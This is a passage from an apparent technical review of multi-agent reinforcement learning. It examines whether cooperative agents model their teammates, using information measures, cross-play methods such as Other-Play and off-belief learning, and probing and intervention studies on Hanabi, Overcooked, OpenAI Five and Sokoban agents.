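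A slightly different script gives the opposite result. Suppose two agents alternate between left and right in step, and their observations don't reveal the time. One agent's action then reveals the other's completely, so action–action coupling is at its maximum. Under both scripts, neither agent responds to the other. Tessera and colleagues allow for this, describing the measure as consistent with conventions or fixed roles.

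The rules for counting make it easy for a property to pass. The researchers take the highest value over all agents, and then over up to four combinations of algorithm and network. They call this conservative, but that is true only of their claims that a property is absent. An estimate made only of symmetrical noise would exceed the average of its shuffled versions about half the time, and at least one of four independent estimates would do so 94% of the time. Many scenarios failed, so the actual estimates are evidently not pure noise of this kind, but passing is weak evidence on its own. Outside MPE, most same-step couplings were between 0.00 and 0.03.

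### Why private information should not help

The measure of private information flow has a more basic problem. An agent that acts alone chooses its action using only its own history, which here consists of $\tau_j$ and $O_j$. The product form of the joint policy therefore gives

$$P(a_j \mid h_i, h_j) = \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$$

Once agent $j$'s history is known, agent $i$'s history can't improve a prediction of agent $j$'s action. The exact value of private information flow is therefore zero for every team with decentralised execution, however much the teammates depend on each other. Messages don't change this, because agent $j$ receives them as part of its observation.

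The positive results in 26 scenarios presumably come from how the researchers estimated the measure. Their estimators compare each moment with the most similar moments on record, which are rarely identical. A teammate's history can then help distinguish moments that the estimators have grouped together. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because shuffling an agent's actions also breaks the connection between those actions and the agent's own history.

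The estimates for agents without memory show that such errors can be large. These agents respond only to their current observation, so their true history–action relevance is zero. But their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.26 in the two versions of Overcooked, and were higher than those for recurrent agents in four of the five original layouts. In the MaBrax task ant_4x2, IPPO agents without memory scored 0.46 and recurrent ones 0.02. The finding that all 37 scenarios showed some dependence on history is therefore weak evidence that agents use their history.

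The two papers' estimates also differ. The 2025 paper reported that the information between observations and actions in two-player Hanabi was 69% of its maximum, whereas the 2026 paper reports values between 0.10 and 0.14.

The memory gap avoids these problems because it compares returns. Directed action information is also better founded than private information flow. It leaves out agent $j$'s current observation, so if agent $i$ has just done something that agent $j$ can now see, agent $i$'s past can help predict what agent $j$ will do. In Hanabi, for example, a player's hint appears in the teammate's next observation and may lead the teammate to play a card.

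### Prediction is not influence

Even a perfect estimate of directed action information would not show that one agent influences another. Suppose two stalkers are watching the same zealot approach, and the first sees it a step before the second. The first stalker's history then helps predict the second's retreat, even if the second never looked at the first. Tessera and colleagues at one point describe this measure as indicating "genuine causal influence", but they later say, correctly, that their metrics quantify statistical dependence and not causal relationships.

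*Information Flows?* (2015) shows that measures of this family can overestimate the flow from one process to another, by crediting one source with an effect that depends on two sources together, and can also underestimate influence. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last action, and both started with left. Both will go left forever, and each agent's own past predicts its actions perfectly, so the measure detects no influence, even though either agent would go right if the other had just done so.

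Testing whether agents respond to one another requires an intervention. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of IPPO agents without memory in two MPE tasks. Performance fell further in Simple Spread, where observations and actions had more mutual information, than in Simple Reference. This confirms that the agents in Simple Spread rely on their observations, but it doesn't show which part of the observations they use. A more specific test would change only the teammate's movements.

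Interventions can also target a convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, located conventions in Hanabi by comparing how often plays succeeded with the success rate expected from the literal content of the hints. They then blocked particular kinds of play to measure how much each contributed.

### Are the tasks to blame?

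Tessera and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that conventions reflect a failure of benchmark design rather than a fundamental limitation of the learning methods. They have good evidence that the methods can do more than many benchmarks require. The same recurrent networks that ignored their teammates in one version of the Prediction Game learned to follow them in another. MAPPO could learn scripts for SMAC battles but had to use its observations once the starting positions varied.

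But the Prediction Game's rules were the same in both versions, and only the learners' training partners changed. The choice of training partners can just as well be part of a learning method, so the experiment shows that training conditions matter but not that the task is at fault.

The training method also affects how well agents from different training runs play together. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, changed only the size of the bonus for random behaviour when training IPPO on two-player Hanabi. The average score of agents paired across runs rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while scores with their own teammates hardly changed. The same remedy failed in another cooperative game, Yokai, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) found that it didn't cleanly close the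 gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in three further tasks.

Forkel and colleagues also give a reason to think that Hanabi makes some demands on memory. Agents without memory needed a much larger bonus before separately trained teams became compatible. The researchers suggest that because these agents remember only their last observation, they have to pack more meaning into each hint, using very specialised conventions. If so, agents with and without memory could earn similar scores in different ways.

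Harder tasks don't necessarily lead agents to reason better. QMIX and MAPPO did poorly when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it, and recurrent agents had no significant advantage on any OvercookedV2 layout. Memory may be of little use on those layouts, or PPO may not have learned to use it. The audit can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures what particular algorithms learned. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that stronger or weaker algorithms might produce different results.

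And a script isn't always a failure, since the best joint policy in the left-right game is one.

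## What does replacing a teammate reveal?

Hanabi players trained with VDN-style team values average almost 24 points out of 25 with the teammates they trained with, but fewer than 3 with players from other runs of the same algorithm. Replacing a teammate measures how much a team's success depends on its members having trained together, but it can't show whether they model each other.

### Cross-play

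Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If runs $A$ and $B$ each produce a policy for agent 1 and one for agent 2, and $J$ is the expected return, the cross-play score is

$$XP(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B) + J(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^A)\Big]$$

Researchers compare this with *self-play*, in which each agent acts with the teammate it trained with.

Suppose that half the training runs in the left-right game settle on "always left" and half on "always right". Every team earns 8 in self-play. Agents paired at random across many runs earn 8 half the time and 0 the other half, so 4 on average. Only the pairing has changed, so the 4 points lost must have come from the match between the two agents' policies.

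An average of 4 also doesn't show that no pair ever earns 4. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a handful of runs can give a misleading average.

### Hanabi with strangers

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduces SAD, which trains Hanabi players with a team value that is the sum of their own values, as in VDN. SAD also addresses the way exploration makes a player's actions less informative to teammates. Suppose a player gives a colour hint if a card is playable and a rank hint if it isn't, and the teammate thinks the card has a 30% chance of being playable. A colour hint should raise that chance to 100%. If the player picks its hint at random 20% of the time, as it might during training, a colour hint raises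 the chance only to 79%.

SAD therefore has each player choose two actions during training. The player takes the exploratory action in the game, and the teammates' networks also receive the action the player currently values most. During execution the two actions are the same, so the players need no extra information.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 SAD teams and paired players across them. They did the same for teams with an extra training task, predicting whether a player's own cards can be played or discarded, and for teams trained with Other-Play, their own method:

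| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + prediction task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. In one badly matched pair, a player hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

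The 12 teams used four different network designs, so agents from different teams differed in more than their random starting weights. A published self-play agent, chosen for its compatibility, averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed only in their random seed.

### Other-Play

Other-Play discourages conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry. If $\phi$ is a random relabelling, Other-Play maximises

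$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

In every training episode, each player sees the game with its own random relabelling, so a rule such as "blue means play your second card" stops working because one player's blue may be the other's red.

In the left-right game, the relabelling swaps left and right. A team that always goes left would earn 4 on average, because the swap sends one agent the other way half the time. The swap doesn't affect a team whose agents follow what they see, so that team still earns 7. Other-Play would therefore select following, which earns 1 point less than always going left with familiar teammates and 3 points more with strangers.

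Hu and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a game of ten levers. Two agents get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Each self-play team settles on one of the nine, so agents from separately trained teams match about one time in nine. Other-Play agents choose the tenth, so they always match.

Other-Play also improved scores when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points in Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

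Other-Play can't remove every convention. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are relabelled. The programmer also has to know the symmetries in advance.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, change how agents interpret each other's past actions. Off-belief learning calculates how likely each hidden situation is as if everyone had followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ so far, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\tau$ is the full history of the game, including what the agent can't see, then

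$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h_i, a) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid h_i, \pi_0)\; Q^{\pi_1}(\tau, a)$$

When $\pi_0$ is random play, a player's choice of hint doesn't depend on the cards, so a green hint shows only that a card is green, not whether to play it. Agents still learn to give useful hints because they are trained on the assumption that their teammates will act sensibly on the facts. In Hanabi, the program first trains a network to predict a player's hand from that player's history under $\pi_0$. It then samples possible hands from the network, simulates the next moves and uses the results as training targets for the agents.

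In a small test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play teams invent a lamp code, which earns 10 points with the partner from their own training run but loses 10 with a partner from a run that chose the opposite code. With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier and the team earns 5 points, regardless of which run Bob comes from.

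The method can be repeated. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as $\pi_0$, so its agents interpret hints as coming from a partner that shares useful facts, and so on upwards. These are the Hanabi scores, with Other-Play on the same network design for comparison. The last column pairs agents with a program that imitates human players:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
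| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 players, who have no agreed meanings for hints, score nearly 21, so conventions add only about 3 points to a self-play score of 24. Yet SAD players lose more than 21 points when paired with strangers. This drop reflects the damage done by misread hints, which is much larger than the benefit of having agreed meanings. Hanabi magnifies the damage because, under the usual scoring, a team that loses all three lives gets zero.

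In theory, off-belief learning gives every run the same policy, but only in games where players take turns. When players choose simultaneously, the programmer has to order their choices, and the second player then treats the first as having followed $\pi_0$. In the left-right game, with a random $\pi_0$, the agents follow what they see and earn 7 under either order, as they do with Other-Play.

### Conventions that every run shares

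Cross-play can detect a convention only if it differs between runs. Hu and colleagues found that their Other-Play agents consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. This convention worked across runs, but the agents averaged 4.05 points when paired with a bot that used colour hints instead. Level 4 off-belief agents scored 21.78 with the same bot.

Language models may share conventions in a similar way. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested Hanabi teams that combined Grok 3 Mini, which averages 14.9 with copies of itself, with o4-mini, which averages 11.3. In preliminary results, the mixed teams scored between these averages. The two models did not learn Hanabi together, but both learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may still use shared conventions even though the mixed teams did not score below o4-mini's average.

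Wolski and colleagues checked whether cross-play between random seeds is too easy a test. They wrote 22 slightly different versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.85 when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired across separate runs of the same version. Pairing seeds therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for pairing independently written programs, at least for this method and game.

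The size of the bonus for random behaviour can matter more than the algorithm. Forkel and colleagues report that four-player IPPO teams trained with a small bonus scored 24.59 in self-play but 0.31 in cross-play, while teams trained with a larger bonus scored 24.34 and 24.10. They also prove that exact gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from any starting point if the bonus is large enough and every history has its own table entry.

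That policy may be poor. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier reduces the reward by 8, removing it and guessing correctly would give a net reward of 2. Agents trained with a bonus large enough to make them compatible instead ended the game for a reward of 1, because Bob acted partly at random and Alice couldn't rely on him to guess correctly after she removed the barrier.

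### Strangers lead to unfamiliar situations

Agents can also fail with partners they didn't train with when there is no convention to disagree about. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, depending on the animal, so Bob can always identify the animal from whether the number is odd or even. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with other Alices, because they had learned about only the bulbs that their own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of those Alices.

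Gessler and colleagues suspected that this was happening in the original Overcooked. They collected situations from games between agents of different runs and used them as starting points for further self-play training. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they couldn't agree on conventions. The average scores were:

| Layout | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
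|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

They conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost vanished. In Coordination Ring, the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71, though this was partly because self-play had improved too.

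Varied starts helped less in OvercookedV2, where one cook may know things the other doesn't. On one layout, only one cook sees the recipe, and it can signal the recipe through arbitrary actions or give up points to display it. Ordinary agents scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play (wrong deliveries lose points), and varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. On another layout, a cook can tell what to make from the ingredients its partner uses. There, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. So even in OvercookedV2, some of the drop from self-play to cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations.

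### Mismatches within a trained team

Agents that trained together can also fail to match in some situations. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents DisQ, a method that looks for such situations without replacing anyone. The agents share a reward, so their estimates of the return they can achieve should roughly agree. For each possible starting state, DisQ takes every agent's highest action value and adds up the differences between all pairs:

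$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a)\Big|$$

It then runs episodes only from states where $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold, set so that about one state in ten qualifies. The tests used Simple Spread with two to six agents, Speaker–Listener, and two grid games, Coin Collector and Knight Wizard Zombies. An episode counted as a failure if its return was as low as those in roughly the worst 5% of the same team's ordinary test episodes.

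In Speaker–Listener, about 11% of the selected episodes failed. When a genetic algorithm proposed the starting states, DisQ raised the failure rate from 8.0% to 18.2% for agents that shared a network, and from 10.8% to 22.7% for agents with separate ones. DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies. In three-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, the states it selected at random led to failure less often than usual.

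DisQ also misses many failures. In two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, 74% of failures had no large difference in values at any step. With separate networks, 82% had one at some step, but only 22% had one at the start, when DisQ measures it.

These results concern low returns, which can have causes other than clashing actions. The agents' value estimates can also differ when their choices don't clash. Under the "always left" script, for example, the two agents' estimates differ by 1.2 or 2.8 because agent 1 knows whether left is correct. The method doesn't carry over directly to VDN or QMIX, because their per-agent values don't estimate the team's return.

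### A teammate model can fail and a simple rule can succeed

Suppose a Hanabi player has a perfect description of its training partner's policy and uses it to interpret every action $u$:

$$P(\tau \mid h_i, u) \propto \pi_{\text{partner}}(u \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid h_i)$$

Hu and Foerster intend their recurrent networks to learn an approximation of this calculation. If the partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, the player is always right to play a card after a colour hint. If a stranger that gives colour hints only for unplayable cards then replaces the partner, the player becomes certain that the hinted card is playable, plays it and loses a life. Its teammate model is detailed but describes the original partner. A player with no model, only the rule "after a colour hint, play the card", would make the same mistake.

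Simple rules can also work with everyone. Bob's odd-or-even rule in the Button Game succeeds with any Alice, and in Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents lose almost nothing with strangers. All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Fails with strangers | Works with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a teammate model | Interprets hints by its old partner's policy | Interprets hints by a policy that all runs share |
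| Follows a simple rule | Always pulls the third lever | Checks whether the bulb's number is odd |

Replacing a teammate can show whether an agent depends on particular teammates, provided that the replacements are varied enough and the situations are familiar. It can't tell us whether the agent has a model of its teammates or only a reflex. In the Prediction Game, for example, Tessera and colleagues found similar drops in performance in agents that could see their teammates and agents that couldn't.

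Many rounds with the same stranger would be more informative, although a simple rule could produce the same improvement as a teammate model, as in the left-right game. Some OvercookedV2 layouts require agents to adjust to a stranger, because the cooks can learn what a signal means only by seeing whether a delivery succeeds. No method that Gessler and colleagues tried averaged more than 23 in cross-play on these layouts, while self-play scores reached 194.

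## Do agents' internal states hold models of teammates or plans?

Researchers have used the internal activity of trained agents to infer which landmark a teammate is heading for, how fast a partner works and which building a team will attack a minute later. There is much less evidence that the agents use this information, and the strongest evidence of planning comes from an agent that plays alone.

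### Readable information may go unused

A linear probe takes a network's internal activity $g$, a list of numbers, and computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w_k$ and leaves the agent's network fixed. If the probe is accurate on new episodes, the activity contains the fact in an easily extracted form.

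An agent may not use the information that a probe can decode from its network. In the left-right game, suppose agent 1 always goes left. The first layer of its network could still respond differently to the two sides, with later layers cancelling the difference. A probe on the first layer would decode the correct side perfectly, even though agent 1's choice doesn't depend on it. If agent 2 also always goes left, a probe for agent 2's action can score 100% by always predicting "left", whatever agent 1's network contains.

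As explained earlier, it takes an intervention to show that the agent uses the information. One way to intervene is to add the probe's own weights to the activity during an episode:

$$g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If agent 1 chooses its side by predicting agent 2's, pushing agent 1's activity towards "agent 2 will go right" should make agent 1 go right.

Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so the experimenter also needs a comparison, such as a random vector of the same size. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) gives an example from a language model that does part of its reasoning in hidden states instead of words. On problems the model had solved that way, setting those states to zero lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, but replacing them with random vectors of the same size lowered it by only 9.5. Most of the drop from zeroing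 evidently didn't come from losing the states' particular content.

### Reading teammates' targets

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash et al., 2018) probed teams of three MADDPG agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent's policy network had two hidden layers and no memory, and its input included the positions of all the landmarks and both teammates. For each of the 25 time steps in an episode, the researchers trained probes to predict which landmark each teammate would end up covering.

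Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and probes on the second layer did worse. The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports accuracy of 55% to 80% for the first layer and close to chance for probes on the raw observations or on the agent's actions. Accuracy was above chance at the first step of the episode, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark, and it rose as the episode went on.

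A network without memory can't contain more information about teammates than its current observation does, so the first layer only makes that information easier to extract. Matiisen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents learned to model intentions. But an untrained layer might also make the information somewhat easier to extract. A linear probe can't compare distances to find the nearest landmark from raw coordinates, but it can approximate the comparison using many nonlinear functions of them. The 2018 paper doesn't compare the trained agents with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from learning.

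The lower accuracy in the second layer would make sense if the network discards information it doesn't need for its choice. According to the journal version, an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate is going where.

Under ordinary MADDPG, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. The training method had to be changed before the probe results meant anything. The first three columns below give the percentage of successful episodes in which each agent covered each landmark, for one training run. The last three give the percentage of episodes in which all three landmarks were covered, in a test where two simple programs went straight to fixed landmarks and left one free.

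| | Covers 1 | Covers 2 | Covers 3 | Only 1 free | Only 2 free | Only 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74 | 25 | 1 | 65 | 42 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 28 | 75 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 5 | 2 | 78 |

Agent 3 could see the two programs sitting on landmarks 2 and 3, but the team succeeded only 5% of the time. So agent 3 made little use of whatever its network contained about its partners. It had coordinated with its original teammates mostly through a convention about which agent goes to which landmark.

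For the probe results above, Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the agents' order in every training episode, so that no agent could assume a particular teammate would go to a particular landmark. According to the journal version, shuffled teams succeeded in 43% of episodes, compared with 55% for ordinary MADDPG teams. With the simple programs, shuffled agents succeeded 40% of the time and ordinary ones 31%. The probe accuracies thus come from agents whose training gave them more reason to watch their teammates than ordinary MADDPG does.

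Neither version of the paper tests giving agents their teammates' targets directly. If that raised the success rate, it would suggest that the agents could use the information but hadn't extracted enough of it themselves. The researchers also didn't alter the activity that the probes read, so they didn't show that any agents, even the shuffled ones, act on it.

### A partner whose speed varies

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained one agent, a recurrent network, to cook in Overcooked with partners of varied ability. They used PPO on the team's reward, with no extra objective for modelling the partner. The partners were pre-trained programs that no longer learned.

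A partner could be quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving soup, or the reverse. Its speed at each job depended on how many time steps it had to wait between actions. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The agent couldn't see these waits, but it had an extra action that assigned its partner to one job or the other. To use this action well, it had to work out what its partner was good at.

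Mon-Williams and colleagues compared it with three other agents:

- an agent without memory;
- a recurrent agent that trained with only one partner;
- a recurrent agent that trained with varied partners but could not assign their jobs.

The full agent made more soup than the agent without memory or the one trained with a single partner, and it tended to put its partners on the job they did faster. The researchers then trained probes to read the partner's speeds from the agent's internal state, averaged over the episode so far. At the start of the episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose in all three recurrent agents, most in the full agent, less in the one trained with a single partner, and least in the one that couldn't assign jobs.

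The single-partner agent is a useful baseline because it had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Its internal state still contained some information about their speeds, presumably because a memory of events in the kitchen also reflects how fast the partner worked. The same effect probably explains some of the full agent's probe accuracy, so the difference in accuracy between the two agents is better evidence of a teammate model than the full agent's accuracy alone.

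The comparison with the agent that couldn't assign jobs is harder to interpret. Its partner apparently changed jobs halfway through an episode, so during the first half the agent could observe the partner's speed at only one of them. This may partly explain its lower probe accuracy. The paper's title also slightly overstates the result, since partner information became more readable in this agent too, though less than in the others.

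The full agent could also adjust to a new partner during an episode. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent with partners that might change partway through. Halfway through a 600-step episode, they replaced a partner that was fast at one job with one that was fast at the other. The agent reassigned the new partner, and soup production recovered. Its internal states came to resemble those from episodes spent entirely with the new kind of partner.

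In a further experiment, agents could see only their own square, their orientation and what they were holding. These "blind" agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode after training with varied partners, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude from these scores that blind agents model their partners too, but a simple rule, such as fetching an ingredient whenever the pot hasn't filled up for a while, might also earn a high score.

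For the agents that could see, good job assignments show that something in the network responds to the partner's speed. The researchers didn't alter the agent's internal state, so they can't say whether the agent uses the information the probes found. They suggest it could help to copy the final internal state from one episode into the start of another with the same partner. If the agent then assigned jobs well from the first step, it would be using something stored in that state.

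The experiment shows that an ordinary recurrent network can learn to track a partner's ability, but jointly trained teams face different conditions. In a standard CTDE run, an agent meets the same teammates in every episode, much as in the single-partner comparison, so their abilities can be built into its weights and it has little to infer. Teammates that learn together could also settle on fixed roles, such as one always cooking and the other always serving, which would make a model of each other's speed unnecessary. Few tasks let one agent directly assign another's job, as this one did. Even here, the pressure to track a partner was easily removed. When the learning agent was faster than its standard speed, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner at all.

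Jointly trained teammates differ from episode to episode in what they have seen and where they are going. An agent might learn to track those facts, and the study does not rule this out.

### OpenAI Five's memory

OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each agent was a recurrent network that controlled one character, and the agents trained with PPO against current and past versions of themselves. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear networks, called decoders, to predict future events from an agent's memory.

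Their training target for an event, such as the destruction of a tower, is 1 just before the event and shrinks for earlier moments:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' $\gamma$ of about 0.999, the target is still about 0.6 a minute before the event. The decoders could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they worked better with the memories of agents that had trained for longer. In a match against the world champions, OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In another game, they stopped predicting an attack after an enemy character arrived to defend the tower.

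Raiman and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of planning. However, the decoders also predicted which of OpenAI Five's buildings the enemy would destroy, and OpenAI Five was not planning those losses. Some situations tend to lead to the fall of a tower, so a decoder can forecast the fall from a memory that describes the situation well. If the same memory also feeds the value estimate, PPO training would further encourage it to encode such forecasts, because destroying towers is rewarded.

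Telling a forecast from a plan would require an intervention. If changing the part of the memory that predicts an attack on the middle tower made the team attack the top one, the memory would be guiding the attack. Raiman and colleagues did not run this test. Their decoders also mostly predict each player's own future, so when all five players have the same predicted target, they could share a plan, or they could be similar networks responding to the same game.

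### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It studies a single agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has no explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues count the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence how it acts.

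The first probes tested for two concepts tied to individual squares of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The agent's recurrent layers have the same grid layout as the board, so a probe for one square could read just the 32 numbers at the matching position. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network had already computed some of what is needed to predict the agent's future moves.

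Bush and colleagues then examined how the agent's plans form. The network makes three internal passes for each move in the game, so forcing the agent to stand still for five moves gave it 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the probes predicted the agent's later moves increasingly accurately. The agent received no new information about the puzzle while it waited, so the improvement must have come from computation. In the Overcooked experiment, by contrast, probe accuracy could rise just because the agent had seen more of its partner.

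Finally, they changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates, in percent, were:

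| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes' results had standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. The agent started to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

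The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a plan for an impossible route is replaced by a better one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found a mechanism for this. Some of the network's weights extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over.

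### Has a team met the same standard?

For a team, the concept might be the landmark that a teammate will cover. The prediction of that landmark should improve while every agent stands still, and changing the prediction should make the agent choose a different landmark for itself. Evidence of a joint plan would also have to show that the agent represents how the landmarks are divided between itself and its teammates, and acts on that division.

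As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown all of this in a jointly trained team. The closest attempt is an informal blog post. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* trained two agents with MAPPO on a small grid, where they start in a shared area and have to reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Neither agent knows the other's goal, and they lose points if they collide. The network is a modified version of the type Bush and colleagues studied.

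A probe on one agent's internal state was used to predict the other agent's corridor. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step. By then, though, the partner may have been in the corridor or right in front of it. The post doesn't compare this result with a probe on the raw observation, which might have done as well by using the partner's position.

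Adding the probe's vector to the agent's internal state slightly shifted the probabilities of its next action but didn't change its longer-term behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

The paper attributes the failed intervention to the probe finding a different direction in the activity from the one the policy uses. This can easily happen if, for example, two units always become active together when the partner heads right, but only the second affects the agent's choice. A probe that relies on the first unit will predict the partner's direction perfectly, but changing that unit won't affect what the agent does. Another possibility is that the agent has little use for the information. Its own goal already determines its corridor, so knowing its partner's corridor would mainly help it decide when to move.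 The failed intervention is compatible with both explanations.

The post also raises the possibility that the probe's success might be an artefact of the two agents sharing weights. This seems less serious, because the partner's goal changes between episodes. Fixed weights can't contain the goal, so the agent has to get it from what it observes.

An attempt to repeat the work in Overcooked with ready-made agents was harder to interpret. Adding a vector associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the agents' internal states had no grid layout, so the author couldn't tell what the change had made the agent do.

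*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) measures the mutual information between agents' hidden states to divide the agents into groups. This might reveal which agents are working together, but it can't distinguish agents that represent each other from agents that only observe the same events. The information measures on behaviour discussed earlier have the same limitation.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, map the outputs of trained networks instead of their internal states. They place a virtual agent, invisible to the others, at many points in the environment and record how the network responds. In a task where robots trained with MADDPG have to fill a shape, the critic's values are highest in the empty centre at first, and the peak moves to the edge as the centre fills. The robots act without the critic, so this map shows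 what training encouraged rather than what a robot computes. In a second task, where prey flee from predators, they map the policy. The prey turn towards the boundaries between the areas closest to each predator. Their networks have no memory, so the prey coordinate their movement without carrying a plan from one step to the next.

### Teammate models by design

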